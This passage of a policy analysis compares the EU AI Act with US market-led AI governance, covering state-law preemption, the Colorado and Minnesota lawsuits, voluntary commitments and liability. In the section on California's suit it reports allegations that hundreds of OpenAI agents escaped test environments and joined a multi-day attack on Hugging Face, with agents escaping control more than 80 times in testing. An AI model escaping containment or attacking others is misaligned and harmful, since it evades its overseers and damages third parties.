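Companies have launched several AI products late in Europe, but the best-known delays had legal causes other than the AI Act. Google left EU countries out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and launched it there that July after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 over a privacy law dispute. Apple blamed EU competition rules when it held back its AI features for iPhones. All three products reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. These cases show that European regulation as a whole can delay products, but not how much delay the AI Act adds.

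Europe's low investment in AI is just as hard to blame on the Act. The United Kingdom has no comprehensive AI law, yet its private AI investment in 2024 was $4.5 billion, compared with $109 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The record of Europe's privacy law is more worrying. In a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store, Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the available apps disappeared after that law took effect and the number of new ones fell by half. But the privacy law affected almost every app that collected personal data, while the AI Act's most expensive duties apply to a much smaller share of products and have not taken effect yet.

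### When one law for everyone is worth it

The strongest argument for the EU's approach is that it protects people whose governments would not have acted. Someone in Bulgaria or Malta has the same rights as someone in Germany, and a small country does not need to write its own AI law. In the United States, an applicant's protection from a biased hiring tool varies from state to state. Providers also benefit, since the Dutch company can complete one assessment and sell its tool in 27 countries.

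The Act also imposes duties that apply before anyone is harmed. A lawsuit can compensate an applicant who discovers that a tool discriminated against her, but most rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down. Requiring providers to check a tool for bias before selling it could help these applicants too, if the providers check honestly.

The main argument against the Act is that it committed the whole EU to one approach very early. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on AI built for particular purposes and had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to add one. The Commission can now add high-risk uses without going back to Parliament, but only in areas already listed, such as employment or education. A danger outside those areas would require new legislation.

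A single rule also gives researchers less to compare. They can study how strictly Germany and France enforce the Act, but not whether outside audits would work better than self-assessment, because neither country may require outside audits before sale.

For everyday uses such as hiring, the EU would probably do better to keep its common requirements and let countries add outside audits for employers. The audits would make tools more expensive to use in some countries, but every country could still accept the same design. Full harmonization is easier to justify for AI models and for the marks on AI-generated images, where 27 different sets of technical rules would cause much more trouble.

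### Does Europe set the rules for everyone?

The law professor Anu Bradford popularized the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, she argues that the effect occurs when the EU has a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving, and must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate product for Europe. The California effect works similarly within the United States.

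Foreign governments may also copy European law. CSIS doubts that such copying explains why American and European frontier rules look so similar. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in 2023, before the EU had finished its rules on general-purpose models, and European negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a reference point.

Companies are more likely to spread the Code of Practice than legislatures are. If a developer tests a model for the European market and fixes a dangerous flaw, Americans who use the same model also benefit. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found the Code's safety measures closely matched leading companies' existing policies. Compliance therefore requires little change from those companies, but the Code's influence is hard to measure because they might have done the same things without it.

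OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the four main kinds of risk named in the Code. The American state laws do not require developers to assess one of these, harmful manipulation, so OpenAI seems to have adopted a European category of risk for all its new models, at least on paper.

Companies can also keep European rules from affecting the rest of their business. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the license barred developers based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images. This required only a paragraph of legal text, not a second model. The Brussels effect is therefore weaker when a company can do without some European customers, and Europeans may go without a product available elsewhere.

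## Market-led governance and the campaign against state AI laws

Supporters of market-led governance think the EU's late addition of rules for general-purpose models is typical of what happens when governments regulate a technology early. They would rely on competition, reputation, voluntary commitments, insurance and general liability law rather than binding rules specific to AI. In the United States, this view has helped drive a campaign by the Trump administration and its allies in Congress to remove state AI laws before any binding federal law replaces them.

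### The case for waiting

Thierer, the R Street analyst who testified against state AI laws, calls the underlying principle "permissionless innovation". Internet engineers such as Vint Cerf had used the phrase to mean the freedom to launch an online service without anyone's approval. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will seriously harm society, and that governments can deal with other problems if they appear.

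Part of the argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. Regulators of a new technology are in an even worse position, because nobody yet knows how people will use it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky added in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer by learning from many small mistakes. A regulator who forbids risky trials also prevents discoveries that would have saved lives.

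Early rules can also protect established companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, as Oklahoma's ice makers did. At a Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that a federal agency should license powerful AI models. Critics pointed out that OpenAI could afford a license more easily than a startup.

Thierer's favorite example is the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided that the private sector should lead its development, and American companies went on to dominate it. But a 1996 federal law, Section 230, shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, so someone harassed online usually could not sue the site. Although the internet's history is good evidence that light regulation helps an industry grow, it is therefore weak evidence that liability corrects the industry's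 mistakes.

Thierer does accept precaution where harm is highly likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A stolen model that helped someone release a virus could cause irreversible and catastrophic harm, and the government may not have proof of the danger until the disaster happens. The disagreement is about how likely and immediate such a disaster has to be before the government acts.

### How markets could correct mistakes

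Competition works fastest. If a bank's chatbot invents account balances, the bank can switch suppliers within weeks, long before a regulator could write a rule. But competition only corrects faults that customers notice and suffer from. Few customers can judge how well a developer protects its models from theft, and a theft would mostly hurt other people. Hugging Face, for example, could not have avoided the July attack by choosing a better AI supplier.

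Insurers can inspect what customers cannot. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined factory boilers before insuring them, which gave owners a financial reason to maintain them. An AI insurer could similarly require outside tests and charge careless developers more. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and they have almost none for AI disasters. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, were seeking permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Private inspection also did not reach every boiler owner, and Massachusetts made boiler safety rules compulsory in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed dozens of people.

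Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes to strangers. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, so a company that expected to pay for the whole accident would buy it.

Now suppose the company has only $300 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth just $6 million to it and it will not buy the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A rich company may make the same choice if victims can prove who hurt them only a third of the time, because the safeguard then saves it only about $6.7 million. Every developer is judgment-proof for an AI-assisted pandemic, which could cost trillions of dollars.

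The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts would add punitive damages when a minor accident could easily have been a disaster, to reflect the larger risk. If a hack that cost its victim $5 million had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion blackout, the punitive damages would be $100 million. But the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which in this case would keep them below $50 million. State legislatures and Congress could change some liability rules, but not this constitutional limit.

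### How well companies have kept their promises

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that supporters of voluntary commitments consider them quicker and more flexible than legislation, and say they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. The supporters seem to have been right about prototypes, since California's SB 53 turned companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty.

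In 2023, the Biden White House obtained the best-known set of promises from companies, eight commitments that included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people identify AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide for each commitment to grade 16 companies on their public disclosures. In the published version, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and the average was 54 percent. An abstract of the study that gives the overall average as 52 percent reports an average of only 17 percent for protecting model weights.

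A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may guard its weights well and keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. But customers, investors and journalists can only reward what they can see, so keeping a commitment that outsiders cannot check does little for a company's reputation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the White House promises. Its July edition grades nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows overall grades and grades in three of the areas for five of the companies.

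| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |

Existential safety covers how well a company has prepared for AI that could escape human control. No company earned higher than a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed it. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the winter 2025 edition, four received lower overall grades this time, and only Meta's improved.

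The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and a group with other priorities might have given higher grades. But the differences between companies are large, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reputation pushes the whole industry toward a common standard. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important commitments while their models grew more powerful. Competition helps explain this, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Each company therefore has less reason to keep such a commitment once its rivals drop theirs.

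### From the moratorium to the executive order

The ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, proposed in 2025, is the closest Congress has come to adopting market-led governance. The House put it in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but has to concern federal money. The Senate version therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, so a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

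Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Senator Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it left children and artists unprotected. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. State officials were divided too. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

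In November 2025, supporters tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left the provision out.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to leftover money from a $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications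 Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

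The advisers' recommendations appeared on March 20, 2026. The advisers made more than two dozen proposals on child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, but gave no details on how to turn them into legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). They asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. A developer might consider any audit an undue burden, even one that a state thought well worth its cost. The recommendations do not bind Congress or direct federal agencies to do anything, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains.

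### What an executive order cannot do

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so each part of the order needs a legal basis beyond the order itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law already violates the Constitution or a federal statute. An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it that power, and no statute clearly gives the Federal Communications Commission power over AI models. An FTC policy statement would explain how the agency interprets the law, but courts could disagree.

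The funding conditions have a similar weakness. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires Congress to state clearly any conditions it puts on grants to states. When Congress created the broadband program in 2021, it did not tell states that an AI law could cost them the money, so a state that lost its share would have a good case. Still, a governor with many rural voters might give up on an AI bill to avoid a dispute over the money, even if the state would be likely to win in court.

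In a proposed statement in July 2026, the FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risked deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the proposal. Where such a state law was still in force, a company could face a state penalty for ignoring it and a federal investigation for obeying it, which is worse for business than the patchwork of state laws the administration wanted to remove.

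### The dispute over Colorado's law

Colorado's original act on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law that Trump's order named, and it became the administration's first major target. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, claiming among other things that the act violated free speech and burdened interstate commerce. The federal government joined the case on April 24.

The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on the patchwork argument behind the executive order. In its view, a company that must prevent unintended differences between racial groups will adjust its software based on race, and the act also wrongly exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department may have chosen this argument partly because a federal civil-rights statute lets the government join equal-protection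 cases that its attorney general certifies as important. The judge let it join on that basis.

Even a complete win on this argument would not help much against other state AI laws. California's law requiring developers to publish a safety framework, for example, does not require anyone to consider race.

On April 27 the court approved an agreement that suspended enforcement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to temporarily block the law. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state finishes its regulations. The agreement also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and its wording does not limit the suspension to xAI.

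Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). If Colorado finished its regulations on December 31 and the court took three months to rule on xAI's request, companies could break the new law until about mid-May without the attorney general being able to act on it.

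As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on whether either version was constitutional. EPIC thinks the replacement may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims. The lawsuit was not the only reason for the repeal, because the governor's working group had proposed a new version in March. But the suit has delayed enforcement of a state law without anyone proving the law invalid.

Minnesota did better by refusing to agree to a delay. Its 2026 law bans AI "nudification", the generation of realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted too much speech. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026).

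The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A later court could still strike down the law, as a federal court did in 2025 with a California law on election deepfakes, and companies can bring such challenges without a federal task force.

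### What filled the gap in 2026

With no federal statute on frontier models, the administration improvised. In June 2026 it issued an order on voluntary testing of models before release and used an export-control order to cut off access to an Anthropic model.

Neither tool suits the job well. A developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary test. An export-control order is binding, but Congress wrote export-control law to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The law has no standard for deciding when a model is safe enough for Americans to use, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. A developer therefore has little way to know in advance how to avoid such an order, and little chance of overturning one.

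A watchdog group has since sued for documents about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The phrase comes from one side of a lawsuit, but the complaint should worry supporters of free markets as much as anyone. They object to regulation partly because officials may favor some companies over others, which is easier without published rules. When the federal government became frightened of a model, it intervened rather than leaving the matter to customers and insurers. It will probably do so again, so the practical choice for frontier models may be between rules that Congress writes in advance and orders that officials invent in an emergency.

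### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in is the most important test so far of using general law against a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which mentions AI. A public nuisance is an activity that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole, such as polluting a town's air.

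Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that the company had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Boone reported that OpenAI told the Associated Press it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

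Other states are using general law too. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and the state's attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight states filed coordinated suits on October 14 accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

Supporters of market-led governance can fairly cite California's suit as evidence for their view. California's definition of a nuisance dates from 1872, yet it may be broad enough to cover an attack that SB 53 did not.

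But the suit depends heavily on state power. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but it has no special reason to pursue dozens of other escapes that did not harm it. Most people endangered by those escapes were not injured, so they could not sue. An attorney general can act against a danger to the public before anyone is hurt and can demand documents before filing a case. California also has hundreds of lawyers and an official who wants to use them. A small state might not be able to afford years of litigation against one of the richest companies in the world.

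A developer can avoid the deception claims by promising less, and SB 53 has the same weakness. A federal floor that set minimum contents for safety frameworks would reduce the incentive to promise less.

The case is also slow. California filed it four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. By then, a court might order changes to test systems that OpenAI had long since replaced.

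### Against a federal floor

| Yardstick | Market-led governance | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against harm | Good when customers can see a fault and the company can pay for damage; poor for theft, escapes and disasters | Adds duties before harm occurs, if someone enforces them |
| Cost of compliance | Lowest at first, but lawsuits are expensive and hard to predict | Higher for developers above the thresholds, and higher still where states add different rules |
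| Learning from experience | Companies try many products but can hide their failures | Reports and audits can produce comparable records, if researchers can see them |
| Speed of correction | Fast for bad products, slow for lawsuits | Congress is slow, though states can strengthen a weak rule sooner |
| Accountability | Customers can leave and injured people can sue, but voters have no AI rules to change | Voters can blame officials for a bad rule, though federal and state officials can blame each other |

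The market-led design does best on compliance costs. A startup that builds a writing assistant should not need a lawyer in every state, and its customers can judge whether the product works. For tools like this, the case for new AI rules is weak. The cost advantage matters much less for the few large developers that would bear the FRONTIER Act's expensive duties.

The market-led design falls furthest short of its own theory in learning, because Wildavsky's trial and error works only if people find out about the errors. The public learned of the July attack because it had an outside victim. OpenAI might never have disclosed an escape that nobody outside the company noticed. Without a duty to report, developers can repeat one another's mistakes, and insurers cannot collect the loss records they need to set prices. A federal floor with incident reporting would therefore make the private insurance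 market work better.

Defenders' best reply is that rules are much harder to remove than products. A floor that is too strict binds every state, and people rarely blame regulators for delaying a medical discovery by five years. Defenders can add that liability law covers dangers nobody thought to list, as the nuisance claim in California may, while a company that complies with a detailed federal rule may stop looking for other risks.

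This argument is strong against licensing every AI product but much weaker against requiring a few of the largest companies to report escapes and let auditors in. Neither duty stops anyone from releasing a useful model. Congress can also keep the benefits of liability by leaving state nuisance, fraud and injury law in force alongside the federal rules. The July FRONTIER Act mostly does this, but it gives verification organizations immunity. Anyone who believes that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful should want Congress to remove that immunity.
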